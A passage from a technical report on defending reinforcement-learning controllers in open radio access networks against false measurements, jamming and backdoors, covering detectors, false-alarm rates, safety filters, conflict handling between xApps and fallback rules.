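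One defence is an additional xApp that combines three kinds of test. Sequence checks look for values that are inconsistent with the preceding ones. An ensemble runs several neural networks on the same input, because a change designed to mislead one may not mislead them all. Gradient tests measure how much a model's output changes when its input changes slightly, because the output is often unusually sensitive to such changes when the input has been altered to mislead the model.

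Accuracy returned to 84% under the first attack and 93% under the second. At 84%, the detector still made twice as many errors as before the attack (16% against 8%). The protected xApp was a classifier, so these figures do not measure how much service a reinforcement-learning agent would regain. The ensemble is also harder to apply to an agent, because sound policies can disagree when several allocations are equally good.

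An earlier experiment by Groen and colleagues, from 2023, comes closer to reinforcement learning. They put autoencoders in front of a learned slicing xApp to protect it from altered KPIs, though the alterations were random noise rather than a deliberate attack. They also suggested comparing an xApp's decisions with statistics of its past behaviour. This could reveal an attack that the autoencoders missed, but only after the agent had started to act on false data.

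### How many false alarms to expect

A false-positive rate means little until the operator multiplies it by the number of checks:

false alarms per day = honest checks per day × false-positive rate

With 50 devices and one record per device per second, the Surrey detector makes 4.32 million checks a day. At the published false-alarm rate of 0.01%, that gives 432 false alarms a day. The rate is rounded to two decimals, so the true number could be from about 220 to 650.

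The table shows the same calculation for larger networks and for MARRS. The two decision intervals for MARRS are examples, and 1% is the upper limit worked out above.

| Detector and network | Checks per day | False-positive rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrey LSTM, 50 devices | 4,320,000 | 0.01% | 432 |
| Surrey LSTM, 500 devices | 43,200,000 | 0.01% | 4,320 |
| Surrey LSTM, 10,000 devices | 864,000,000 | 0.01% | 86,400 |
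| MARRS, 6 cells, one decision per second | 518,400 | Up to 1% | Up to 5,184 |
| MARRS, 6 cells, one decision per minute | 8,640 | Up to 1% | Up to 86 |

With 10,000 devices, the Surrey detector would raise a false alarm every second on average. Whether this matters depends on how the network responds to an alarm. If the controller only discards the record, the agent loses one record in 10,000, which probably does little harm. If an engineer has to investigate every alarm, even 432 a day is too many.

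Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.01%, the chance of two in succession would be one in 100 million, and a network of 50 devices would have such a pair about once every 23 days. False alarms are unlikely to be independent, however, because two successive sequences of ten records can share nine. The operator should measure the actual rate on its own network over several weeks, with the detector's responses switched off.

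### Unusual but honest traffic

A detector learns what is normal from its training data. Alimohammadi and colleagues used three hours of emulation with 50 devices, which included no public holidays, power cuts or football crowds. They acknowledge that their detector may raise more false alarms if its training data does not cover the full range of conditions that produce honest reports. Their testbed also left out radio propagation and interference, which make KPIs less regular in a real network.

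Operators also use anomaly detection to find ordinary faults. *Machine Learning-Driven Anomaly Detection for 5G O-RAN Performance Metrics* (2025) describes an xApp that looks for devices whose abnormal KPIs lead to low throughput, so that the operator can act before customers notice. A security detector could flag the same devices as attackers. If the controller then discarded their reports, a slice or handover agent would lack the data it needed to respond to a real problem.

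Retraining the detector on recent data reduces such errors. *XAInomaly* (2025), which presents an autoencoder for traffic anomalies, argues that the model of normal behaviour has to adapt as traffic and network layout change. But an attacker can exploit this adaptation by falsifying reports gradually. If a compromised cell could raise its reported values by 2% between weekly retrainings without an alarm, and each retraining accepted the new level as normal, the values would be 67% too high after 26 weeks. An operator can detect this by running an older version of the detector beside the new one and investigating if their results diverge.

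Some attacks produce accurate reports. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) points out that a phone can truthfully report a poor channel or a heavy load that its owner created on purpose. The agent has to respond to that load, so discarding the report as false would make matters worse.

### An attacker who knows the detector

The Surrey detectors were tested against simulated attackers who changed values at random and did not try to avoid detection, so the detection rates do not apply to an attacker who has studied the detector. The group also warns that the detectors may miss slow, stealthy changes. The published scores for MARRS are for an attack designed to get the steering software to assign devices to the attacker's cell. A cell operator who knew about MARRS would also want to keep the reconstruction error below the threshold.

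To test against such an attacker, the tester should look for the largest harm that false reports can do without setting off an alarm. For a dishonest cell, this means maximising

number of devices gained, subject to e ≤ τ

where e is the reconstruction error and τ the threshold. Suppose the best attack that stays below the threshold gains the cell 10% more devices, compared with 248.5% without a detector. The detection rate for this attack would be zero, yet the detector would have prevented most of the harm. If the undetected gain were 200%, a detection rate of 99% against careless attackers would be little comfort. As in a robustness test, the tester should try more than one search method.

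The attacker can also disable the detector. According to *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN*, manipulated data can make autoencoder-based detectors fail outright. Detectors based on large language models kept running on the same kind of data and produced results in under 0.07 seconds, but their accuracy needed improvement. Whatever model the operator uses, the controller should treat a crashed or unresponsive detector as an alarm. Otherwise, an attacker could remove the protection by crashing the detector.

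Recent work describes similar methods. *From Telemetry to Intelligence*, a November 2026 survey of data in open radio access networks, still names LSTM-based anomaly detection as the mitigation for poisoned KPIs.

### Evidence the attacker cannot change

If the attacker controls enough of the measurements, no detector can tell which are false, however good its model. Suppose four sources report the load on a cell, two reporting 5 and two reporting 9. If the attacker may control two sources, either pair could be false. An accurate fifth source would identify the correct pair, because three sources would then agree. In general, an operator who faces q false sources needs 2q + 1 measurements of the same quantity.

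Al-Eryani proves a version of this rule for a network in which load spreads between neighbouring cells and measurements arrive over time. With noise-free measurements, a monitor can work out the network's true state despite q corrupted channels only if that state can still be determined after removing any 2q channels. Otherwise, an attacker can make a safe state and an unsafe one produce identical measurements, and a detector on those channels could not tell them apart even with unlimited training data. The Surrey experiments are consistent with this result because they measured performance in cases where detection was possible.

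The monitor can tolerate more corrupted channels if the operator needs it to determine less about the network. In a simulated ring of six cells with two trusted counters, a monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel when determining the full state, two when determining only whether a particular cell was overloaded, and three when determining only whether the total load was too high.

Trusted measurements help more. Counters inside the base station, such as the share of PRBs in use, measure real traffic without relying on phone reports. With three such counters, the monitor could work out the state of the ring even if all six channels based on phone reports were false. Unexpectedly, two counters in adjacent cells protected the ring better than two placed far apart. The best positions could differ in another network, so an operator should calculate them for its own layout.

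These results assume that the base stations are honest and that a simple linear model describes the network. They do not apply to the Rogue Cell attack, in which the cell itself produces the counters. To detect a dishonest cell, the operator needs figures from equipment that the cell's owner does not control. For example, the operator could compare the cell's reported throughput with the amount of data that the operator's core network sends to the cell.

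*Cross-Layer Detection of Wireless Misbehavior Using 5G RAN Telemetry and Operational Metadata* (2025) also relies on agreement between sources. Individual radio measurements fluctuate too much to identify an attacker reliably, so the method looks for contradictions between them. A phone that reports a very poor channel while receiving data quickly and with few errors would stand out, even if each figure was within its normal range.

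But sources can agree and still be wrong, as when the compromised distributed unit described earlier understated the broadband slice's demand and adjusted the buffer figures to match. Al-Eryani demonstrated a similar problem with a monitor that assigns trust to software agents by comparing their messages. One agent's trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02 when it alone was wrong, but when false measurements misled all the agents consistently, no score fell below 0.48, although the network had left its safe range.

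### What to do after an alarm

The first Surrey detector tags suspicious reports and leaves each xApp to handle them. The later one has a policy that the operator can change. In the example policy, the controller discards every report that the detector flags as false. It also informs the network's management if the deviation is moderate or large, and blocks the base-station unit that sent the report if the deviation is large. The experiments tested only the discarding of reports.

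Under this policy, nobody is notified of small deviations, which are the kind a careful attacker would use. An operator should at least count them for each cell and phone, and investigate any source that produces many more than its neighbours.

Blocking a unit is risky because the alarm may identify the wrong one. An intruder on the E2 path could insert absurd figures into an honest cell's reports and make the controller cut that cell off. Kakani, Balannagari and colleagues (2025), in *Securing O-RAN*, propose other automatic responses, including quarantining a hostile xApp, throttling traffic and detaching compromised phones. Each needs stronger evidence than discarding a record does. Detaching a phone on a false alarm disconnects a customer who may be making an emergency call.

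Discarding a record leaves a gap in the agent's inputs, and its neural network needs a full set. If the software filled the gap with zeros, the slice agent's inputs would show an empty buffer and no demand, and the agent might give broadband its minimum of 3 PRBs. Repeating the last accepted value is safer for a few cycles but becomes misleading as traffic changes. The developer should include such gaps in training, and the operator should test the agent with them.

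An xApp can also give a doubtful report less weight instead of discarding it. In the *XAInomaly* design, the traffic-steering xApp requests a score for how reliable the detected anomaly is and uses it in its handover decisions. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the developer would have to include this score in the inputs during training, since the policy could not use it otherwise.

If the reports remain doubtful, the controller can switch to a simpler rule. But as Al-Eryani shows, an attacker who can push the network far enough to trigger the monitor can force this switch at any time. The simpler rule may therefore have to run for hours during busy periods, and the operator should test the service it provides under those conditions.

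## Protecting an agent that keeps learning from jamming

If someone jams a transmission, the network correctly records a failure, and an agent that keeps learning in service learns from it. What the agent learns no longer holds once the jamming stops. The attacker needs a transmitter in range but no access to the controller. Detecting false reports and checking for poisoned training data do not protect the agent, because the data is accurate. Robust training of a fixed policy does not help either, because the policy is sound at first and the harm comes from later updates.

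### How a failed transmission changes the policy

After each decision, Q-learning adjusts one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose α = 0.1 and only the immediate reward counts. Serving a request earns a reward of 3 on one part of the spectrum and 2 on another. If a jammer blocks the better part, the reward there is 0, and each failure lowers the agent's estimate for that part by 10%. After four failures the estimate has fallen from 3 to 1.97, which is below 2, so the agent switches to the worse part.

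When the jamming stops, the estimate stays at 1.97 because the agent updates only the estimate for the action it takes. One successful try would raise it to 2.07 and reverse the mistake, but the agent would make that try only through random exploration. An agent that chose among 21 allocations and explored in 1% of its decisions would try any particular one about once in 2,100 decisions, or about every nine minutes with a 250 ms cycle. In a deep Q-network, the failures may also lower estimates for similar situations that the jammer never affected.

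*Safe and Accelerated Deep Reinforcement Learning-based O-RAN Slicing* (2023) recommends starting with little exploration and reducing it further, so that random choices do not disturb service. This protects users during normal operation but slows recovery after jamming.

### A jammer that learns

In *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) simulated a base station that used Q-learning to allocate 11 PRBs among requests from 30 phones. Each request had a priority from 1 to 5, and the reward was the total priority of the requests served. Requests with a total priority of about 4.5 arrived in each 0.23 ms slot, and the agent served about 3.0 of that, so it had to choose which requests to serve even without an attack.

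The jammer had a limited energy budget and could block between one and five PRBs at once. It had no access to the agent's model or the priorities. It used reinforcement learning to choose its targets, based on which PRBs were in use and on the failure notices that phones send when data does not arrive. Shi and colleagues compared it with a random jammer and a "myopic" one that maximised its immediate effect. The table gives the results after the jamming stopped, for a budget of five PRBs. The last column shows what the total loss would have been if the agent had recovered instantly.

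| Jammer | Recovery time, slots | Largest loss per slot | Total loss | Total if recovery were instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 2,038 | 2.71 | 1,410 | 1,357 |
| Myopic | 1,365 | 1.77 | 889 | 886 |
| Random | 1,202 | 2.27 | 1,141 | 1,137 |

In the worst case, the learning jammer removed about 90% of the reward while blocking fewer than half of the PRBs. Shi and colleagues report that it increased recovery time by up to 77% and caused up to 59% more total loss than the myopic jammer. Random jamming is a more useful comparison for an operator because it requires no learning. The learning jammer caused 24% more loss than the random one with five PRBs, and less than 1% more with four.

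The recovery times also need careful reading. Shi and colleagues measured the average reward over the past 1,000 slots, so even an agent that recovered instantly would take about 1,000 slots to show it. During that time the average would climb in a straight line, and the accumulated loss would be

½ × 1,000 × largest loss per slot

The values in the last column come from this formula and account for 96% of the learning jammer's total. Most of the measured harm therefore happened during the attack. The lasting damage to the policy was small, although the paper presents it as the attack's distinctive feature.

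A period of 2,038 slots lasts less than half a second. An agent with a 250 ms cycle would take more than four minutes if it also needed about 1,000 updates beyond the averaging period, though a different agent may need a different number.

Learning also helped the agent during the attack. The myopic jammer followed a fixed rule that the agent gradually learned to work around, so the agent's reward rose while the jamming continued.

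### Suspending updates

The most direct defence, which Shi and colleagues call Q-Protect, stops updating the Q-values when the running average of the reward falls by 10%. The agent then keeps acting on what it had learned up to that point.

The agent keeps learning from jammed results until the alarm goes off. If the average covers 1,000 slots and jamming removes 90% of the reward, this takes about 111 slots. A jammer that removes only 8% of the reward never sets off the alarm. An operator can limit the damage done before an alarm by saving the policy regularly and, after the alarm, restoring a copy from before the decline began. The xApp that Polese and colleagues trained on live data already saved and restored its model in this way between rounds of training.

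Shi and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot get around Q-Protect because nobody outside can force the base station to update. But an attacker can stop the base station from updating for as long as the jamming lasts. Suspending updates does not stop the interference, so transmissions continue to fail and the agent cannot learn to avoid the affected PRBs. An ordinary change in traffic can also lower the reward by 10%, and the agent would then stop adapting when it needed to.

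### Making the agent harder to predict

The other defences interfere with the jammer's learning. RandomOpt picks at random among the actions tied for the highest Q-value, which does not reduce performance if the Q-values are accurate. RandomTop picks at random among all actions whose Q-value is at least half the highest. This makes the agent less predictable but can reduce service when there is no attack. Neither scheme helps against a random jammer, because it does not predict the agent's actions.

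MisNACK changes how phones send failure notices. If some of a phone's PRBs still work, the phone sends its notice on one of them, so a jammer that listens only to the PRBs it has blocked will miss it. If the jammer has blocked them all, the phone sends several notices, so the jammer overestimates its success. An operator cannot introduce this defence by changing the agent alone, because the phones must change too.

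Every defence shortened recovery when at least three PRBs were jammed, but the randomising schemes lengthened it when only two were jammed, although the loss of reward was small in that case. RandomOpt, RandomTop and a combination of Q-Protect, RandomTop and MisNACK reduced the loss of reward in most cases. Q-Protect alone reduced it less, which is plausible if only a small part of the loss came from a damaged policy.

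The combination performed best overall, but its benefit was modest. In a smaller cell with five PRBs, it cut the total loss from 418 to 321 when the jammer could block two. A random jammer caused a loss of 308 without any defence, so the combination removed most of the learning jammer's advantage over a random one. When the jammer could block only one PRB, the loss rose slightly with the combination, from 253 to 267. The 2023 journal version calls defence against this attack viable, which is fair if "viable" means that the defence reduces the harm.

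*Robust Network Slicing* (Wang, Gursoy and Velipasalar, 2023) takes randomisation further by treating the slicing agent and the jammer as opponents in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The method trains several policies and calculates how often to use each one, aiming for a mixture that gives the opponent nothing to gain by changing strategy. In simulation, it outperformed two other ways of combining policies.

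For example, suppose band A carries 10 Mbit/s and band B carries 6 Mbit/s, the agent uses one band at a time, and the jammer can block one. An agent that always used A would get nothing once the jammer noticed. If the agent instead uses A with probability p and B otherwise, it averages 6(1 − p) Mbit/s when the jammer blocks A and 10p Mbit/s when the jammer blocks B. These are equal at p = 0.375, so the agent then averages 3.75 Mbit/s whichever band the jammer blocks. Without a jammer, the same mixture averages 7.5 Mbit/s, a quarter less than always using A, so an operator might switch to it only when it suspects jamming.

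### Decoy transmissions and their cost in power

A base station can also give the jammer false targets. In *Smart Jamming Attack and Mitigation on Deep Transfer Reinforcement Learning*, Salehi, Zhou and colleagues (2024) simulated a slicing agent that starts with knowledge from an earlier task and adapts it. The base station protects the agent by using an extra antenna to send decoy signals that carry no user data.

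The jammer halved throughput and increased latency by 60%. Compared with the network under attack, the defence raised throughput by 80% and cut latency by 70%. Throughput therefore fell to 50% of normal and recovered to 90%. By the same calculation, latency rose to 160% of normal and then fell to 48%. Decoys have no obvious way to reduce latency so far below normal, so the two latency percentages may describe different conditions.

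Decoys use power, which Salehi and colleagues include in their model but do not measure. Suppose a base station sends user data on six PRBs and decoys on three others at the same power, which raises its transmission power by 50%. If the jammer can block three of the nine signals and cannot tell them apart, it blocks an average of two real ones instead of three, a reduction of one third.

The method works only if the decoys look real. No phone is waiting for a decoy, so blocking one produces no failure notice, and a jammer that learns from those notices could come to ignore decoys. A fully loaded cell may also have no free PRBs for decoys.

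### Broken service agreements

Shi and colleagues measured only reward, so their results do not show which customers lost service. Tashman and Cherkaoui repeated this type of attack in April 2026 and counted breaches of each slice's service-level agreement. A base station with 11 PRBs served three slices, and the jammer could block up to five PRBs. The agent was a double deep Q-network, which uses two neural networks to avoid overestimating the value of its actions.

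The table applies their rule for the share of requests served over the last 20 slots. The numbers of requests are averages.

| Slice | PRBs per request | Requests in 20 slots | Required share | Share after one failure | Share after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 5 | 12 | 85% | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| Low delay | 3 | 8 | 95% | 87.5% | 75% |
| Machines | 1 | 6 | 80% | 83.3% | 66.7% |

The low-delay slice could have one failure without breaking its agreement only if it had 20 requests in the window, one in every slot. In practice, the agreement allows no failures.

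The attack often caused violations of the low-delay and machine slices' service agreements, at nearly the same rate for both, but barely affected broadband. This is because blocking broadband would take all five PRBs in the jammer's budget, while blocking both of the other slices takes only four and causes two failures. Most of the harm would again not show up in total throughput.

After the jamming stopped, broadband recovered faster than the other two. The agent's average reward eventually returned to the level of an agent that had never faced an attack. Tashman and Cherkaoui did not test a defence.

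The simulation should make recovery easy. The cell has 11 PRBs and the three slices together need nine, so the right decision is always to serve every slice that has a request. An agent in a crowded cell would have to relearn harder choices.

The reward may have slowed recovery. The agent loses 2 points per slot for every slice in breach, while perfect service earns an average of only 0.61 points per slot with the published weights and request rates. The penalty for two breaches is therefore more than six times the reward for perfect service. It continues until the failures leave the 20-slot window, even if the agent now decides correctly. The agent cannot connect the penalty with its cause because its observations contain no record of recent failures. Adding each slice's served share to the observations would give it that information.

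### From the base station to an xApp

In all four studies, the learning agent runs in the base station, not in an xApp. Shi's agent acts every 0.23 ms, while the near-real-time controller acts at most once every 10 ms. Lu and colleagues list the work by Tashman and Cherkaoui among attacks on open-RAN controllers, but none of the four studies tested jamming as a way to corrupt an xApp's learning.

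An xApp with a 250 ms cycle would receive one set of KPIs for about 1,100 such slots. Averaging over these slots would dilute the effect of a short burst of interference, but it would also hide which transmissions failed, making the cause harder to find.

An agent's exposure to jamming depends more on its reward than on its location. Lacava and colleagues built a slice agent whose reward is the ratio of PRBs granted to PRBs requested, which does not count failed transmissions. Jamming could still lower this reward indirectly, because phones need more capacity to resend lost data. If the broadband slice requested 60 PRBs instead of 30, even the largest allocation, 42, would give a ratio of only 0.7. But that agent learned offline, so a low reward in service would not change its policy. An assessor should therefore find out whether an agent updates in service and which parts of its reward depend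 on successful transmissions.

### Freezing the policy or letting it adapt

A frozen policy cannot learn from jammed transmissions. The O-RAN specifications require agents to train offline first but still allow fine-tuning on live data from E2, according to *Intelligent Closed-loop RAN Control with xApps in OpenRAN Gym* (2022). An xApp that complies with them may therefore still learn from jammed transmissions.

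How much performance an agent loses by being frozen depends on how much the network changes. In 2021, Polese and colleagues took an agent trained on traffic dominated by broadband and let it continue learning on an emulated network where every user had the same demand. At the 80th percentile, cell throughput was 2 Mbit/s higher than with the frozen version, and the agent still handled the old traffic about as well. Service dropped temporarily while the agent was learning.

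An operator can get much of this benefit without live updates. The deployed policy stays fixed while the operator records new traffic, retrains a copy on an emulator, tests it and then installs it. Polese and colleagues could explore 45 network configurations at once offline, but only one at a time on a live network. The operator should exclude or label records from periods of suspected jamming, or the copy will learn the same wrong behavior, only more slowly. The new policy must also be exposed to simulated jamming before release, because a fixed policy cannot adapt to interference as Shi's agent did with the myopic jammer.

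There is little evidence on agents that keep learning in service. Lu and colleagues found that research on continual learning in open radio networks mostly concerns traffic classification and intrusion detection, not control. They found no O-RAN study that compared scheduled retraining with retraining triggered by a change in conditions. The field also has no common rules for when to promote a new policy or how to return to an old one, so an operator has to agree on both with its supplier before the agent goes live.

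## Limiting the agent's decisions and falling back to simpler rules

An attacker may get past every defence described so far, so an operator also has to limit the harm that a bad decision can do. Some controls restrict or replace the agent's commands, and others take control away from the agent. Most can act before anyone knows whether a false report, a backdoor or a training mistake caused the bad decision. Researchers built most published designs to cope with learning errors and changing traffic, and rarely tested them against an attacker.

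### Hard limits on actions

A hard limit is a rule that no command may break, such as a minimum number of PRBs for each slice. The slice agent that Lacava and colleagues poisoned already had a minimum of 3 PRBs, but this was too low to protect the broadband slice, which the backdoor cut to that minimum.

A higher minimum protects users better but can leave capacity idle. The table shows an example in which broadband needs 30 PRBs during the attack and 5 in a quiet hour.

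| Minimum for broadband, PRBs | Capacity lost in the attack | PRBs idle in the quiet hour |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 67% | 5 |
| 20 | 33% | 15 |
| 30 | 0% | 25 |

To reduce the idle capacity, the operator can set the minimum for each hour from several weeks of past traffic, or let the scheduler lend unused PRBs to other slices if the base station supports this. Both options are safer than lowering the minimum whenever the slice requests less, because a compromised distributed unit could then remove the limit by understating demand.

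Limits can also apply to how fast an allocation changes. If a slice could lose at most 2 PRBs per 250 ms cycle, a fall from 30 to 3 would take 14 cycles, or 3.5 seconds, and a trigger that lasted one cycle would take 2 PRBs from the slice instead of 27. The limit would also slow the response to legitimate surges in demand. In a full cell, one slice can grow only as fast as the others shrink, so a slice that suddenly needed 36 PRBs instead of 10 might wait more than three seconds for them.

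If a handover agent were limited to ten transfers a minute, an attacker would need five minutes to make it move 50 phones to the wrong cell. The cap should cover only transfers meant to balance load. If it also blocked transfers that keep phones connected, passengers on a train leaving the cell would lose their calls. However, an attacker who falsifies signal-strength measurements (RSRP) could make a harmful transfer look necessary and so avoid the cap.

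*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha et al., 2026), a survey of 106 papers, describes a design called AURA that combines limits on settings with dwell times and deadbands. A dwell time is the shortest period for which a setting must stay in force, and a deadband is a range within which changes cause no action. Both slow an attacker who needs many changes. However, a dwell time also keeps a bad setting in force for longer, so the operator's emergency stop must be able to override the dwell time.

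A limit inside the xApp gives no protection against the vendor who wrote the xApp, so the operator should enforce the limit in software that this vendor does not control. The base station is the best place, because a limit there also applies to commands altered in transit.

### Limits sent over A1

An operator with thousands of cells can distribute limits as A1 policies. Hoffmann and colleagues describe how the near-real-time controller returns feedback on these policies over the same interface. The operator can use this feedback to find cells where a limit is not in force.

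In *SafeSlice*, Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein (2025) present a slicing agent that receives its latency limits this way. They trained it with a 10 ms limit for virtual-reality gaming, then lowered the limit to 5 ms in some tests. The agent still broke the limit far less often than the alternatives, but more often than when the limit stayed the same. These tests covered legitimate policy changes, not false ones.

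A latency limit restricts the result of an allocation but lets the agent choose the allocation itself. The controller can check that an allocation meets a minimum number of physical resource blocks (PRBs) before applying it, but to check a latency limit it has to predict the latency or measure it afterwards.

An intruder in the non-real-time controller who can create A1 policies could use them to loosen the agent's limits. The operator should therefore keep in the base stations a second, wider set of limits that no A1 policy can change, and require a person's approval for any policy that loosens a limit.

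### Replacing an unsafe allocation

A safety filter sits between the agent and the network and replaces commands that it predicts will do harm. In *SafeSlice*, the agent divides a simulated cell among video, voice and gaming slices every 100 ms:

1. The agent observes each slice's share of the traffic in the last 100 ms and proposes an allocation, *a*.
2. A second model predicts the average latency of the gaming users under *a*. Its inputs are the traffic shares, the proposed allocation and the last measured latency.
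3. If the prediction is within the operator's limit, the base station applies *a*.
4. Otherwise, the filter lists the allocations with an acceptable prediction and picks the one closest to *a*.

Step 4 solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖a′ − a‖² subject to Ĉ(κ, a′) ≤ ω

Here a′ is the replacement, κ the traffic shares, Ĉ the predicted latency and ω the limit. Suppose the agent proposes 50% of the capacity for video, 35% for gaming and 15% for voice, and the model predicts a gaming latency of 14 ms against a limit of 10 ms. If (45, 42, 13) and (30, 55, 15) are both acceptable, the filter picks the first because it is closer to the proposal, at a distance of 8.8 compared with 28.3. Staying close to the proposal preserves most of the efficiency the agent has learned.

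Nagib and colleagues compared this design with two agents that had no filter. One used the same reward, which already penalised high latency. The other used a Lagrangian method, which trains the agent on

reward − λ × (latency − limit)

and raises the weight λ for as long as the agent breaks the limit. The filter reduced violations by up to 93%, average latency by up to 83% and the use of capacity by up to 22%. The last figure must refer to the Lagrangian agent, because the agent with the ordinary reward used the least capacity of all. It did so by breaking the latency limit in every category of test, so some of the filter's extra capacity is simply the price of keeping the limit.

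Researchers disagree about whether limits belong in training or in operation. Lu and colleagues cite a slicing system by Zangooei and colleagues that treats service agreements as explicit constraints in training and reportedly commits fewer violations while it learns. Nagib and colleagues object that constraints applied only in training cannot handle conditions the agent has not met. Their results support this, since the Lagrangian agent did well when test conditions resembled training and badly when traffic or limits changed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing* (2022) adds that such an agent can still break its constraints until training has converged. An operator that buys a finished policy cannot change its training but can add a filter.

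The filter depends on accurate predictions. Their root-mean-square error was 4.42 on a latency scale from 0 to 50, nearly as large as the stricter 5 ms limit. An operator could add a safety margin, but one equal to this error would lower the limit to about 0.6 ms. In these tests the errors did little harm overall, since a filter with perfect predictions performed only slightly better. The published algorithm also has no step for an overloaded cell in which no allocation meets the limit, so the operator has to decide in advance which slice loses capacity.

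These tests all used changing traffic, but none included an attacker. The design should work best against a poisoned policy. If a trigger made the policy give the gaming slice too few resources, the filter would predict high latency and override the command, unless the trigger's values also distorted the prediction. False reports are a harder problem because the filter uses the same figures as the agent. If a compromised distributed unit understated the gaming traffic and its latency, the filter would approve an allocation that was far too small. Giving the filter measurements from a separate source, such as traffic counts from the core network, would make it harder to mislead both the filter and the agent at once.

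In Nagib and colleagues' design, the agent queries the prediction model over A1. If the model runs on the non-real-time controller, the round trip has to fit into every 100 ms cycle, so running a copy of the model on the near-real-time controller would be safer.

### Settling conflicts between xApps

A safe command from one xApp can become harmful when another xApp acts at the same time. The three kinds of conflict described earlier for rApps also occur between xApps. Wadud and colleagues use the O-RAN ALLIANCE's names for them: direct (over the same parameter), indirect (over the same KPI through different parameters) and implicit (an unintended side effect).

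The operator can prevent direct conflicts by allowing only one xApp to write each parameter in each cell. The other types of conflict need a component that monitors the results. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes one for the near-real-time controller. A monitor compares every KPI with its target. When a KPI misses, a detector looks up which parameters xApps changed recently and which KPIs those parameters are known to affect. It then classifies the conflict and passes the names of the xApps and the parameter to a mitigation controller.

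Intervening adds signalling and delay and disrupts other control loops. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) therefore adds a step in which the controller chooses whether to tolerate a conflict between xApps, wait and observe again, or intervene at once. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) evaluates a related method in a simulated network with four xApps, which handle handover settings, load balancing, coverage and energy saving.

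Tests on radio hardware are small. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) describes an over-the-air experiment by Sultana and colleagues in which two xApps independently changed the PRBs of slices serving three phones. Wadud and colleagues say commercial controllers may have to host hundreds of xApps. The number of pairs that could conflict rises from 6 with four xApps to 19,900 with 200.

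The xApps in these experiments have competing goals, but none is malicious. A malicious xApp could hide a conflict by falsifying KPIs, because the monitor starts an investigation only when a KPI misses its target. It could also cause the mitigation controller to block a benign agent, because the detector looks at recent changes and might attribute the conflict to whichever agent acted last. The operator should at least assign priorities itself rather than let xApps declare them.

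Sandbox testing can find conflicts between applications before they are installed. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) describes PACIFISTA, which profiles applications under controlled conditions and uses statistical distances to rate how severe their conflicts are. PACIFISTA does not arbitrate between individual commands on a running network, and an xApp that behaved well until a trigger appeared would pass the test.

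Wadud and colleagues find significant gaps in checking whether an intervention worked and in handling conflicts between rApps and xApps. They also cite evidence that a badly configured mitigation system can make KPI violations worse. An operator should therefore measure user data rates before and after each intervention, and reverse the intervention if the rates fall.

### Returning to a rule or an earlier policy

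When limits and filters are not enough, the controller can stop using the agent's decisions. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Network Slicing*, a neural network predicts whether the agent's next action would break a slice's service agreement. If it predicts a violation, a baseline policy decides instead. Violations reached 15% without this switch and fell to about 1% with it. The 2022 test covered the agent's learning errors and did not include an attack.

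The fallback rule has to be fast as well as safe. Nagib and colleagues criticise OnSlicing, a similar design from 2021, because its fixed rule searches a grid of possible allocations, which takes too long for real-time control. An operator should measure how long its fallback rule takes on the controller when all cells fall back at once, since a widespread attack could cause that.

The operator can also restore an earlier version of the policy, as it can after jamming. This does not help if the vendor put a backdoor in every version, and false observations may mislead an older policy just as easily. Because the cause is often unknown when an alarm sounds, it is better to switch to a fixed rule first, then test the earlier version before restoring it.

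False reports can also mislead a fixed rule that relies on reported demand or RSRP, so the fallback should avoid the suspected inputs. A constant split of 30, 10 and 10 PRBs uses no measurements, so false KPIs cannot change it, but it wastes capacity whenever demand differs from the plan.

### When falling back is worth the cost

Fallback after a false alarm replaces a good policy with a worse one. The Intel Labs figures give an idea of the trade-off. The handover agent's coverage rate was about 0.31 Gbit/s normally and 0.16 Gbit/s when an attacker altered its inputs, against 0.2 Gbit/s for the strongest-cell rule. Let p be the probability that an alarm is genuine, and assume that the attack does not affect the rule. Keeping the agent gives an expected rate of

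0.16p + 0.31(1 − p) = 0.31 − 0.15p

This falls below 0.2 only if p exceeds 0.73. With these figures, an operator should switch to the rule only if at least about three in four alarms are genuine, and the share may be much lower for a detector of rare attacks. Switching would never help against radio interference alone, which left the agent at about 0.23 Gbit/s. An operator that cares more about the worst case than the average could reasonably accept a lower p.

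Frequent alarms can also keep the agent out of use. If each of the 432 daily false alarms calculated earlier for 50 devices led to ten minutes of fallback, and the alarms came at random, the simpler rule would be in control about 95% of the time. Al-Eryani warns that an attacker could force the switch to the rule, which could also keep the agent out of use.

The response can instead become stricter as evidence accumulates. A single alarm could tighten the hard limits for a few minutes, which does little harm if the alarm is false. Several alarms from independent sources could trigger the fixed rule. While the rule is in control, the agent can keep proposing actions without the network applying them, so that engineers can check whether its decisions have returned to normal before they reinstate it.

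### What operators allowed in 2026

An agent that makes 345,600 decisions a day in every cell makes too many for people to approve individually, but they can approve its limits, its policy versions and unusually large changes. Network vendors broadly agree with this approach, according to Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks*. Nokia's Oguz Sunay told the outlet that "the operator's policy must govern the outcome" and that people belong at the governance and approval layer.

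Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that the operator keeps human approval for critical changes. Other changes already happen automatically. Deutsche Telekom says that its RAN Guardian, which went live in Germany in November 2025, triggered more than 100 corrective actions in its first month. During the Carnival season in February 2026, it checked 611 sites and adjusted the five that reached peak load. RAN Guardian uses Google's Gemini models and is not a reinforcement-learning xApp, but operators of either must decide which commands need human approval.

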